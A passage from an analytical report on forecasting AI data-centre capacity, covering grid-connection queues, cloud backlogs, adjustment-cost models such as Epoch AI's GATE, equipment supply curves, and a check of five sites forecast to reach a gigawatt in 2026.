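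The formula's 26.5 months for a gigawatt site falls within the range of 1 to 3.6 years in Epoch AI's data. Updates arrive irregularly, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when Epoch AI first records it above one gigawatt. The data cover only prominent sites with strong evidence of AI use, so they can help estimate when a project will finish but not how many projects fail.

### The queue for grid power

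*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that building a data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. The average wait for grid power is four years from the first request, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years. A forecast therefore needs a separate date for the grid connection.

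In the example, suppose that project A already has power and that the developers of the other three applied for grid connections when they began planning. With a four-year wait, project B gets power in July 2030, C in October 2030 and D in January 2031. Expected capacity at the end of 2029 falls from 0.57 to 0.1 gigawatts, and expected capacity at the end of 2030 falls from 1.24 to 0.57 gigawatts. Developers who generate their own power can avoid some of this wait.

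The best public record of such a queue comes from ERCOT, which operates the grid in most of Texas. Large users had requested 63 gigawatts by the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 the total was 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The record for demand on the ERCOT grid is about 85 gigawatts.

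PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, has no directly comparable list, because developers there apply to their local utilities. Adding up the utilities' figures would count a developer twice if it applied to two utilities.

Duplicate requests are a sensible response to a long and uncertain wait. Large companies routinely secure land in several places and drop the sites that run into trouble. If each application has a one-in-three chance of providing power in time, a company that needs one site can raise its chance to 70 per cent by making three independent applications. Several developers may also file separate requests in the hope of winning the same tenant, and landowners file requests to make a site easier to sell. If every buyer applied three times and built once, only a third of the requests would lead to a connection, even though no buyer had abandoned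 a data centre it needed.

Texas has been trying to remove weak requests. A state law, Senate Bill 6, introduced a study fee of at least $100,000 and required applicants to document their control of the site. On 18 June 2026, regulators approved rules under which ERCOT studies requests of 75 megawatts or more in batches instead of one at a time (Interconnection.fyi, *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*, 2026). Developers in the first batch, Batch Zero, must post security of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT also checks a sample of them for equipment orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with future users.

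Projects totalling about 205 gigawatts, 326 in all, had qualified provisionally by late July. Projects totalling another 274 gigawatts had no suitable earlier study, and projects totalling 20 gigawatts lacked the technical model that ERCOT required. Of the provisional total, 65 gigawatts qualified as "base load", a category that includes projects that had completed earlier studies. Another 114 gigawatts will receive only as much power as the study finds room for in each year from 2028 to 2032, and ERCOT had yet to classify the other 25 gigawatts. A forecaster should therefore use a project's yearly allocation, once ERCOT publishes it, rather than its requested total.

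On 3 August Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered a pause on new data-centre connections until ERCOT and the regulator had audited the queue. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that this could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, six times the security a developer posts. If a delay costs this much, a developer may still find it worthwhile to hold a spare place in the queue.

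In September, ERCOT told utilities which projects it had conditionally included (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). A project can still lose its place if it fails verification or does not correct its technical data. Officials expected the first group to resume in mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* gives April 2027 as the original deadline for the study results. The pause makes a later date more likely.

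Most of the requests in ERCOT's queue are less than a year old, so few have had time to succeed or fail. In April 2026 ERCOT had 5.9 gigawatts of large loads in operation and another 3.2 with permission to start. The loads in operation equal about 1 per cent of the 474 gigawatts in the queue, but with so many recent requests this is not a success rate. Estimating one properly means taking all requests from an earlier year and following them until they connect or withdraw. In May ERCOT (2026) proposed a historical adjustment of this kind for its demand forecast.

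Until such figures are available, forecasters have to rely on analysts' estimates, which range widely. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 of the 410 gigawatts in the April queue to be "phantom" demand, which leaves 24 per cent. In *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, Ascend Analytics assumes that 55.4 per cent of proposed loads succeed. It also cites an ERCOT forecast that cut the utilities' figure for total demand in 2030 from 208 gigawatts to 138. If existing demand makes up 85 gigawatts of each total, ERCOT expected 43 per cent of the growth that the utilities forecast.

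The estimates differ partly because the utilities' figures are based on contracts and signed letters from company officers, while the queue includes every request filed. A quarter is a reasonable starting estimate for a request about which nothing else is known, and about half for one backed by a contract. These shares already allow for duplicates and abandoned projects, so multiplying them by the 67 per cent survival rate from the Dodge records would count many of the same failures twice.

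Connected sites also use less power than their permits allow. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9.0 gigawatts of approved load, but adding up each site's highest demand in a single month gives 3.9 gigawatts, or 43 per cent of that total. Some of the approved sites had not opened, and others were still filling up. A permit therefore limits how much power a site can use but does not show how much computing it can run.

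### Cloud contracts are claims on capacity

Cloud companies also report a backlog of computing that customers have agreed to pay for but have not yet received. Most of it appears in their accounts as "remaining performance obligations". A cloud company may have signed these contracts before it had the building, power or accelerators to fulfil them.

CoreWeave, which rents out computing on Nvidia accelerators, depends partly on data halls that other companies build. One of them, Core Scientific, said in its results for the third quarter of 2024 that it planned to begin deliveries by the middle of 2025. A quarter later it promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. In its filing for the second quarter of 2025, it reported delays from weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that satellite images from late October showed several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas,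 without cooling equipment, and concluded that the company would miss its target.

Unless the customer cancels, a contract delayed like this stays in the cloud company's backlog, because the company earns the revenue only when it supplies the computing. The backlog can therefore grow because customers sign more contracts or because halls open late, and the total alone does not show which.

Converting a backlog from dollars into gigawatts requires knowing the price and length of the contracts. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected CoreWeave to sign about $35 billion of new contracts by the first quarter of 2026. At an illustrative price of $12 billion per gigawatt per year, that would buy about 0.6 gigawatts for five years or one gigawatt for three. CoreWeave's guidance of 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026 is more useful, because a forecaster can check it against buildings and power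 connections.

The same gigawatt can appear in several backlogs. An AI company signs a contract with a cloud company, which leases a hall from a developer, who orders transformers and applies for a grid connection. All four records refer to the same future capacity. A forecaster should trace each contract to a site and count that site's gigawatts once, on the date its hall, power and accelerators are all due to be ready. If a contract names no site, the forecaster can use it as evidence of demand but should not add capacity for it.

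## Estimating what faster delivery costs

The forecasts so far take the pace of suppliers and builders as given. Buyers can sometimes pay for faster delivery, and what they pay enters the budget equation through the adjustment cost A and the price p, which rises when buyers all order at once. If either rises, the same budget buys fewer gigawatts.

### The quadratic cost and a steeper one

Investment theory usually makes the adjustment cost quadratic. Suppose a company owns capacity that would cost V dollars to replace at an unhurried pace, and it adds a fraction x of that capacity in a year. It pays

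total cost = V × (x + τx²/2)

The first term is the price of the capacity without any hurry, and the second is the adjustment cost, which depends on the timescale τ, in years. If V is $300 billion and τ is one year, a company that expands by 20 per cent pays $60 billion for the capacity and $6 billion in adjustment costs. Expanding by 40 per cent costs $120 billion for the capacity and $24 billion in adjustment costs.

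Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could change the world economy, uses this formula for ordinary capital, with τ at one year. For compute it uses a more general version with an exponent n:

total cost = V/(nτ) × [(1 + τx)ⁿ − 1]

V is now the value of the world's existing compute at the frictionless price, meaning the price buyers would pay if speed cost nothing extra. Setting n to 2 gives back the quadratic formula. The defaults for compute are an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years. Two further formulas express the result as multiples of the frictionless price:

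average cost = [(1 + τx)ⁿ − 1]/(nτx)

cost of the last unit = (1 + τx)ⁿ⁻¹

If the world doubles its compute in a year, x is 1 and τx is 2. Units then cost an average of (3⁴ − 1)/8 = 10 times the frictionless price, and the last unit costs 3³ = 27 times that price.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost, compute defaults | Cost of last unit, compute defaults | Average cost, ordinary capital | Cost of last unit, ordinary capital |
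|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 2 | 3 |

Epoch AI chose a steep curve because, according to its introduction to the model, producing many chips in a short time significantly raises the marginal cost. Chipmaking relies on lithography machines, advanced packaging and specialised chemicals, which are hard to scale up. This is a reason for an exponent above 2, but not for 4 specifically, which Epoch AI assumed rather than estimated.

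Epoch AI based the timescale on a study of 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. These build times don't show what anyone would pay to have a plant sooner.

Epoch AI suggests an exponent of 3 to 5 and a timescale of one to four years. Doubling the stock in a year costs an average of 2.3 times the frictionless price at the low end of both ranges and 156 times at the high end. Even for ordinary capital, which economists have studied for decades, the timescale estimates that Epoch AI cites range from about 0.1 to 10 years. Epoch AI warns that GATE's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones.

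The defaults also give an odd result when the stock of compute does not grow. GATE assumes that 30 per cent of compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and its formula applies adjustment costs to replacements as well as additions. Replacing that 30 per cent would therefore cost 2.3 times the frictionless price, even though the factories that made the old chips already exist.

The equation in *GATE* is a better basis for setting the timescale by hand than the paper's explanatory table. According to the table, with a quadratic cost and a timescale of one year, a company that spends an amount equal to the value of its capital stock loses about 70 per cent of the money to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of 27 per cent, with the other 73 per cent becoming capital, so the two shares seem to be swapped in the table.

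### What buyers paid for chips in 2025

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers thus added about twice the stock they began with, and GATE's defaults imply that they paid 39 times the frictionless price. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent figure of a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over a year, for which the multiple is 24.

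Chip prices show no effect of that size. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 per cent in 2025 dollars. Each dollar also bought 91 per cent more performance, so buyers got about three times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024.

The same data allow a more direct test of GATE's default curve. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch AI uses as its unit of measurement. They sold about 13 million of these that year, at an average of roughly $15,000 each. If $15,000 was the frictionless price, spending in 2025 was about twice the value of the stock at the start of the year. At that level of spending, the curve gives growth of about 50 per cent, roughly a quarter of the stock's actual growth.

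For the multiple of 39 to be right, the frictionless price would have to be under $400. The $15,000 price was arguably never frictionless, because it already included the margins that suppliers can charge when chips are scarce. GATE's starting price has the same problem, since it comes from what buyers were paying for H100s during the boom. But Nvidia's gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent implies that equipment selling for $15,000 costs it about $4,000. That $4,000 includes the margins of memory makers and other suppliers, which may also be high, but they would have to make up nine tenths of it to bring the frictionless price under $400.

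Comparing Google's chips with Nvidia's gives another rough upper limit on the scarcity margin, because Google buys its chips from manufacturing partners without paying Nvidia's margin. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Scarcity explains at most part of that gap, since the designs differ and Nvidia could probably charge a premium even without a shortage. Together, the two comparisons suggest that fast growth raised chip prices by a factor of no more than two to four, unless Nvidia's suppliers were also earning very large scarcity margins. The ordinary-capital settings, which give a multiple of 2 when the stock triples, fit this better than the compute defaults.

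Another reply is that suppliers had expected much of the growth. GATE's cost depends on how fast the stock grows, whether or not anyone planned for it. A packaging plant that ordered its machines two years ahead can double its output at close to normal cost, while one that receives the same orders without warning has to pay for overtime and air freight and outbid others for tools. Suppose suppliers have prepared to add 100 per cent to the stock and buyers want 125 per cent. If only the unexpected 25 per cent carries GATE's penalty, the average cost of all the additions is 1.2 times the frictionless price, compared with 15 times under the unmodified formula. Nvidia's purchase commitments help because suppliers then know years ahead how much to prepare for.

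Some evidence does suggest that faster expansion costs more. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024 and then rose roughly 100 per cent a year. It therefore improved least when the industry was expanding fastest, as we would expect if adjustment costs are convex. But Nvidia's Blackwell generation also arrived in late 2024, which could have produced the same pattern on its own.

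A forecaster who still wants to use GATE's curve should measure growth in chips or gigawatts. GATE measures it in computing power, so its estimated cost of faster growth rises when chips improve, even if factories make no more of them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, but the load on factories came only from the 65 per cent increase in chips. Similarly, if compute per watt rises by 40 per cent, tripling compute takes only about twice the power capacity, which lowers GATE's multiple from 39 to 10, though that is still too high for chips.

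These tests cover only chips. The prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* exclude most of the cost of servers and the entire cost of the building, and the quantities include delivered chips that are not yet running. Rushing a construction site could cost proportionally more than rushing a chip order.

### Costs inside the firm and prices outside it

*External and internal adjustment costs* (Mussa, 1977) distinguishes two reasons why fast expansion is expensive. Internal costs arise within the expanding firm when crews install equipment in a hurry, new staff need training, and mistakes need rework. External costs come from the higher prices that suppliers charge when demand rises.

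Internal costs depend on how fast the firm expands and belong in A, while external costs depend on orders from all buyers and belong in the supply curve for p. A small cloud company that triples in size while the rest of the industry doesn't grow will have high internal costs but pay ordinary prices. If it doesn't grow while everyone else triples in size, it will pay high prices for the few replacements it needs.

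GATE combines both in one curve for the whole world, and nearly all the reasons it gives for the curve's steepness concern suppliers. A forecaster who uses GATE's cost as A and also lets p rise with total orders will therefore count the same scarcity twice. Estimating A from a developer's own projects and p from market prices is safer.

A developer can estimate its internal costs by comparing a rushed site with a similar one built at a normal pace. The difference includes overtime, express freight, temporary buildings and redone work. It should also include the cost of equipment that arrives early and sits idle. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, so buyers who wait three months can get the same compute for about 9.5 per cent less. The servers and networks for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion. If the same rate applies to all of them, receiving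 them three months before the power is ready wastes about $2.5 billion, much of which would not appear in the construction budget.

The two kinds of cost also affect later supply differently. Overtime and rework use up labour and materials, while a higher price for a transformer goes to its manufacturer, which may use the money to expand.

### Expansion in large steps

Plants tend to invest in bursts, which a smooth convex cost curve does not capture. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, estimated several kinds of cost from American plant records and found that a mixture of convex and non-convex costs fitted best. A non-convex cost does not rise smoothly with the pace of investment. An example is a fixed cost for each expansion, regardless of the expansion's size.

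Their data covered about 7,000 large manufacturing plants between 1972 and 1988. In 8 per cent of the yearly observations, the plant's investment or disinvestment was less than 1 per cent of its capital. In 18 per cent, investment was more than a fifth of the plant's capital, and these bursts made up about half of all investment. A model with only convex adjustment costs could not reproduce the years of almost no investment, or the way plants respond weakly to small changes in profitability and strongly to large ones.

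Suppose a developer has a site for one gigawatt, and each expansion costs $200 million for permits, grid studies and bringing in contractors, whatever its size. Each step also has a cost for speed, equal to $2 billion times the square of the gigawatts added. Building everything at once adds $2.2 billion to the basic price, nearly all of it for speed. Ten equal steps also add $2.2 billion, but nearly all of it is fixed costs. Three equal steps add only $1.27 billion, so the developer will build a third of a gigawatt at a time, pausing between steps.

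Applying a curve like GATE's to a single site is therefore a mistake. A campus that goes from 0.2 to 1.2 gigawatts in a year has added five times its existing capacity, and the default formula gives an average cost of 366 times the frictionless price. But the developer has probably just finished one large phase that it planned from the start. For a single site, a fixed cost per phase plus a modest charge for shortening the schedule is more realistic.

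Bursts of investment partly average out across many plants. Cooper and Haltiwanger found that a model with only convex costs matched total investment reasonably well, although such models tend to be inaccurate at turning points. A smooth cost curve may therefore be good enough for estimating the industry's total investment in a steady boom, but it is least reliable when many developers start or stop building at the same time.

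### Prices for turbines, memory and labour

The clearest price increase is for turbines, with GE Vernova's forecast rise of almost 50 per cent per kilowatt in 2026, though a change in product mix may explain part of it. The price of a finished gas plant rises by less because the turbine is only part of the cost. If the turbine is a third of the cost, a 50 per cent increase in its price adds about 17 per cent to the plant's cost per kilowatt, before any rise in construction costs.

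The high memory prices that slowed PC sales also raise the cost of a data centre. With 2.83 kilowatts per accelerator and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory on each accelerator, one gigawatt needs about 2.8 million stacks. Each extra $500 per stack adds $1.4 billion per gigawatt, or 3.5 per cent of the $40 billion that Nvidia earns per gigawatt of Vera Rubin. A long-term contract can delay the increase, so a buyer's own contract price is a better input to the estimate than the spot price.

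Wage premiums for electricians, pipefitters and other skilled trades affect cost less than timing. Buildings, land and utility works cost about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If skilled labour accounts for a quarter of that and a developer pays 30 per cent more to attract crews, the cost rises by $0.9 billion, or 2.4 per cent of the site's $38 billion total. Few developers would delay a site to save that much. When a project is short of electricians, the region probably has too few, and higher pay then mostly moves them between sites.

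When estimating the cost of faster delivery, a forecaster should count only price increases for the same product or the same amount of compute. Nvidia earns more per gigawatt from Vera Rubin than from Grace Blackwell, but a gigawatt of Vera Rubin also does more work, so the higher revenue does not by itself show that buyers are paying for faster delivery.

Rental prices are useful here because they can track the same chip over time. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones appear, so scarcity probably raised prices by more than 30 per cent over what they would otherwise have been. This increase measures the scarcity of compute already in operation, but not how much a factory would charge to deliver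 a new chip sooner.

### Fitting a supply curve to two points

The supply curve p = p₀(1 + βQ^η) has three unknown parameters, p₀, β and η. Two observations can determine only two of them, so a forecaster has to choose the curvature η first. The simplest choice is η = 1, which makes the curve a straight line.

GE Vernova's customers, for example, signed contracts for 21 gigawatts of turbines between April and September 2025, an annual rate of 42 gigawatts. In the first nine months of 2026 they signed for 52 gigawatts, an annual rate of 69. We assume a price per kilowatt, relative to 2025, of 1 in 2025 and 1.5 in 2026.

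1. The slope is the change in price divided by the change in quantity: 0.5/27, or 0.0185 per gigawatt.
2. Extending the line back to zero orders gives p₀ = 1 − 42 × 0.0185, or 0.22.
3. Dividing the slope by p₀ gives β = 0.083.

At orders of 100 gigawatts a year, the line gives a price 2.1 times the 2025 level. A curve with η = 2, fitted to the same two points, gives 2.4 times. At 150 gigawatts, the line gives 3.0 times and the curve gives 4.5. Two points can support a forecast close to the observed range, but further out the forecast depends mostly on the choice of η.

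The supply elasticity summarises the same data in one number, the percentage rise in quantity that goes with a one per cent rise in price. It equals the logarithm of the quantity ratio divided by the logarithm of the price ratio, which here is ln(69/42)/ln(1.5), or about 1.2.

That elasticity describes contracts, many of them for delivery years away. GE Vernova shipped about 5 gigawatts of turbines in the third quarter of 2025 and about the same a year later, so the higher price brought almost no extra deliveries. The company plans to raise output by 50 per cent by 2030, which would give an elasticity of 1 when compared with the 50 per cent price rise. Budgeting requires the price at which suppliers accept orders, but forecasting deliveries requires the elasticity of output, which was close to zero over one year and may be about 1 over five.

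All three elasticities assume that demand moved while the supply curve did not. If suppliers add capacity between the two observations, the fitted curve will be too flat. Suppose that, with today's factories, doubling orders from 10 to 20 gigawatts would raise the price from $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, but suppliers expand while orders grow, so the price reaches only $45 billion. A forecaster who fits the two observed points gets an elasticity of 1.7 when the true short-run figure is 1, and will underestimate how much a sudden surge in orders would raise the price. Rising steel prices or wages cause the opposite error, because they raise the price regardless of how much buyers order.

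Chip data show how misleading a supply curve fitted to prices and sales can be. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024, and its spending figures imply that combined sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 roughly tripled. Because supply expanded along with demand, a curve through those two points slopes downwards, which wrongly suggests that buyers could get a discount by ordering more in a shortage. In 2025 the price fell to $26,000 and sales dropped by about three quarters as buyers moved to Blackwell. A curve through 2024 and 2025 slopes slightly upwards, but only because demand for an ageing product was disappearing. The prices are also partly assumed, since Epoch AI models them as declining gently over the chip's life.

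A better estimate requires an event that changes demand without changing suppliers' costs. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, used American tax credits, which make equipment cheaper for buyers but should not change the cost of producing it. A 10 per cent credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 per cent, so suppliers captured between a third and two thirds of the subsidy. The effect lasted several years. Goolsbee estimated the short-run supply elasticity at around 1. Prices rose most for equipment with large order backlogs and little competition from imports, which is also the situation for turbines and large transformers today. Wages in the industries that made the equipment also rose.

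Karl Whelan's *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) disputed Goolsbee's result. Tax incentives had coincided with changes in equipment makers' costs, and once Whelan controlled for their input prices, the link between incentives and equipment prices disappeared. Later revisions to the price data also weakened Goolsbee's finding. His estimate is therefore best treated as one plausible value for equipment with a long queue, not as a general rule.

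Price changes during temporary events can also be hard to interpret. House and Shapiro argue in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* that buyers of long-lived equipment care little whether they buy this year or next, so they will rush to use a short-lived subsidy until the price has risen by its full value, whatever the slope of the supply curve. This could affect transformers, which last for decades, if a tax break is about to expire. It matters less for accelerators, because a buyer who purchases early gets an older chip.

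For data centres too, the forecaster should record suppliers' input costs and capacity alongside prices and orders. For a turbine, that means the price of its castings and the maker's planned output. For an accelerator, it means the price of memory. If prices rise while input costs and capacity are steady, demand is the likely cause.

Price quotes avoid most of these problems. A developer can ask one manufacturer, on the same day, to price the same turbine for two delivery dates. If a 2029 slot costs $100 per kilowatt more than a 2031 slot, a gigawatt costs $100 million more, or $50 million for each year saved. Demand, input costs and the product are the same in both quotes, so the difference is the price of faster delivery, though it may include a discount for committing early. It applies only to one buyer, because another buyer then gets the later slot. If the manufacturer won't offer a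 2029 slot at any price, the developer has reached the ceiling on output, and a cost curve can't give the right delivery date.

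## Combining the stages into a delivery date and checking it

A manufacturer's quote gives a date for one item. A forecast of when a whole site will open has to combine separate estimates for chips, buildings and power, and the combined date is usually later than any of them.

### Steps in a row and lines side by side

When one step cannot begin until another ends, their delays add. Suppose a grid operator takes 12 months on average to study a connection, and the utility then takes 18 months on average to build it. The average total is 30 months. If the two steps are independent, the spread grows more slowly than the average. With standard deviations of 6 and 8 months, the total has a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²), or 10 months. If the total follows a bell curve, it exceeds 43 months one time in ten. Adding the durations that each step exceeds one time in ten gives 48 months, which is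 too pessimistic.

Work on chips, buildings and power proceeds at the same time, and the site opens when the slowest of the three is ready. If each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and the three are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. The site is then almost as likely to open late as on time, even if each supplier has honestly given fairly reassuring odds.

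The average wait also lengthens when a site needs several lines to finish. Suppose three lines run at once, each takes two years on average, and their waits follow the exponential pattern that a constant conversion rate produces. The first line finishes after an average of eight months, a third of two years, because any of the three can finish first. The second takes another year on average. The last takes two more years on average, because the expected remaining time in an exponential wait doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The site therefore waits an average of 3.7 years, and only a quarter of such sites would open within two years.

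Exponential waits vary a lot, so waiting for the slowest of several adds less delay when durations are more predictable. If three independent waits follow bell curves with the same mean and standard deviation, the slowest takes, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations longer than the mean. If each line takes two years on average, with a standard deviation of six months, the site takes about two years and five months on average.

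Shared causes of delay change these results. If the three lines always ran late together, the chance of opening on time would be 80 per cent instead of 51, and three exponential waits that always ended together would average two years instead of 3.7. Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a court order stops all work on the site, and that each line's 80 per cent already allows for it. Without the order, each line's chance of being on time is 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. The overall chance that all three are on time is therefore 0.9 × 0.89³, or 63 per cent. If the forecaster had left the court order out of the 80 per cent, accounting for it would lower the overall chance from 51 per cent to 0.9 × 0.51, or 46 per cent.

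Delays at different sites can also share a cause. The Texas pause on new connections, for example, can hold up many projects at once, so early sites are less likely to offset late ones.

### Finished halls without power, and chips without halls

Speeding up the slowest line helps only until another line becomes the slowest. If chips will be ready in month 20, the building in month 24 and power in month 30, getting power a year earlier moves the opening up by only six months, because the building won't be ready until month 24. With three exponentially distributed waits that average two years each, halving one of them cuts the average time to opening from 3.7 years to 3.2, and removing it cuts the average to 3 years.

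At its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, Meta put many of its servers in weatherproof tents, which go up faster than conventional halls, but the tents then had to wait for power. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, five tents in the northern part of the campus had complete roofs by January 2026. By the end of August, all twelve northern tents looked finished, but none was running because the gas plants that will supply them were not ready. Epoch AI expected six to start by the end of November 2026. It puts the start of the other six at July 2028, when a third gas plant is due, and calls that date conservative. Those six have room for about 154 megawatts of IT power and could stand idle for nearly two years.

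An idle tent costs Meta little if it is empty. Filling the six tents with servers and networking equipment would cost about $4 billion, at Epoch AI's average of $26 billion per gigawatt, and the equipment would lose value while it sat unused. Satellite images cannot show whether Meta has installed it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. Microsoft has opened more capacity since then. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the company's Fairwater site in Fayetteville, Georgia, grew from 321 to 636 megawatts of IT power in June 2026. Microsoft has also taken over a 900-megawatt expansion in Abilene that OpenAI gave up. These expansions are not enough to tell whether Microsoft still has idle chips, because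 more chips kept arriving in the meantime.

Idle chips and idle data halls are not yet delivered capacity. A forecaster who adds Nvidia's shipments to the capacity of new buildings will count the same compute twice.

### A range of dates for one site

Suppose a developer secures funding for one gigawatt of facility power on 1 January 2027 and already has its land and permits. It applied for a grid connection 18 months earlier. With the average four-year wait, 30 months remain, made up of the 12 months of study and 18 months of building work used above. The Federal Reserve formula gives about 27 months to construct the facility itself. The chips are due under contract at the end of 2028, in month 24. We assume the completion time for each stage has a bell-shaped distribution, with standard deviations of ten months for power, six for the building and four for chips.

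The chance that everything is ready by a given date is the product of the three separate chances.

| Ready by the start of | Chips | Building | Power | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 50% | 31% | 27% | 4% |
| July 2029 | 93% | 69% | 50% | 32% |
| January 2030 | 100% | 93% | 73% | 68% |
| July 2030 | 100% | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| January 2031 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Installation and testing then add three months to every date. The site therefore has a 10 per cent chance of opening by June 2029, a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2029 and a 90 per cent chance by November 2030. A forecaster who used only the average for the slowest stage, 30 months for power, and added three months would have predicted October 2029, but the chance of opening by then is 32 per cent.

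In a forecast that sums many sites, this site should count as about 0.51 gigawatts at the end of 2029. If the developer plans to open in phases, each phase needs its own row of dates, because the first hall may need only a small part of the power.

Getting power a year sooner would bring the even-chance delivery date forward by less than four months, to early September 2029, because the building would then usually be the last item to be ready.

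A delay that affects several stages at once mostly shifts the late end of the range. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the state pauses both construction and grid work for a year, the median opening date moves about two months later, to late February 2030, but the date by which opening is 90 per cent likely moves from November 2030 to March 2031. The developer may also abandon the project, and a 10 per cent chance of that lowers the probability of opening by April 2030 from 68 to 61 per cent.

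### Five sites that were due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

On 4 November 2025 Epoch AI named five American sites that would probably pass one gigawatt of facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. These forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, when all five sites were already well under construction, so they are an easier test than the invented site above.

Epoch AI now publishes IT power, so checking the forecasts requires a conversion. The table multiplies Epoch AI's IT power figures for the end of November 2026 by 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and by 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. These multipliers follow the defaults in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

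| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Estimated month reached | IT power (MW) | Facility power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 | 1.2 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1,246 | 1.7 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | March 2026 | Not reached | 636 | 0.8 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Not reached | 676 | 0.8 |
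| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | November 2026, unconfirmed | 824 | 1.2 |

None of the five met its date. Two sites have passed a gigawatt and a third probably has.

**New Carlisle**, which Amazon built for Anthropic, passed a gigawatt about two months late. It needed Buildings 12 to 16 to get there, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that satellite images from February 2026 showed unfinished generators beside them. Epoch AI estimates that these buildings started on 23 March, based on how long earlier ones took from a similar state. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, which tracks data centres through permits and satellite images, also dates the first gigawatt to March. The site runs on grid power, and Cleanview counts it as the first gigawatt data centre. A developer applying for a connection today could not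 count on getting this much grid power as quickly, because the queues have lengthened.

**Colossus 2** was about four months late. Elon Musk announced on 17 January 2026 that it was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. xAI had saved time by starting with an existing building and placing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so the building and power were ready before the cooling and servers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts IT power at 490 megawatts in early April and 946 megawatts in mid-June. The June figure combines chip counts from a SpaceX filing with separate calculations of the cooling and turbine capacity visible on the site. xAI had projected 12 months from the start of construction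 to a gigawatt, and it took about 15 and a half, which was still the fastest of the five.

**Fairwater Atlanta** was a borderline case, as Epoch AI noted when it made the forecast. Its last two buildings for Microsoft were still being commissioned in May 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that they opened in June, three months after the forecast date. The whole site now has about 0.76 gigawatts of facility power, and Epoch AI projects no further growth. Most of this miss is therefore an error about size, which more time will not correct. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* lists the campus at 859 megawatts, also below a gigawatt.

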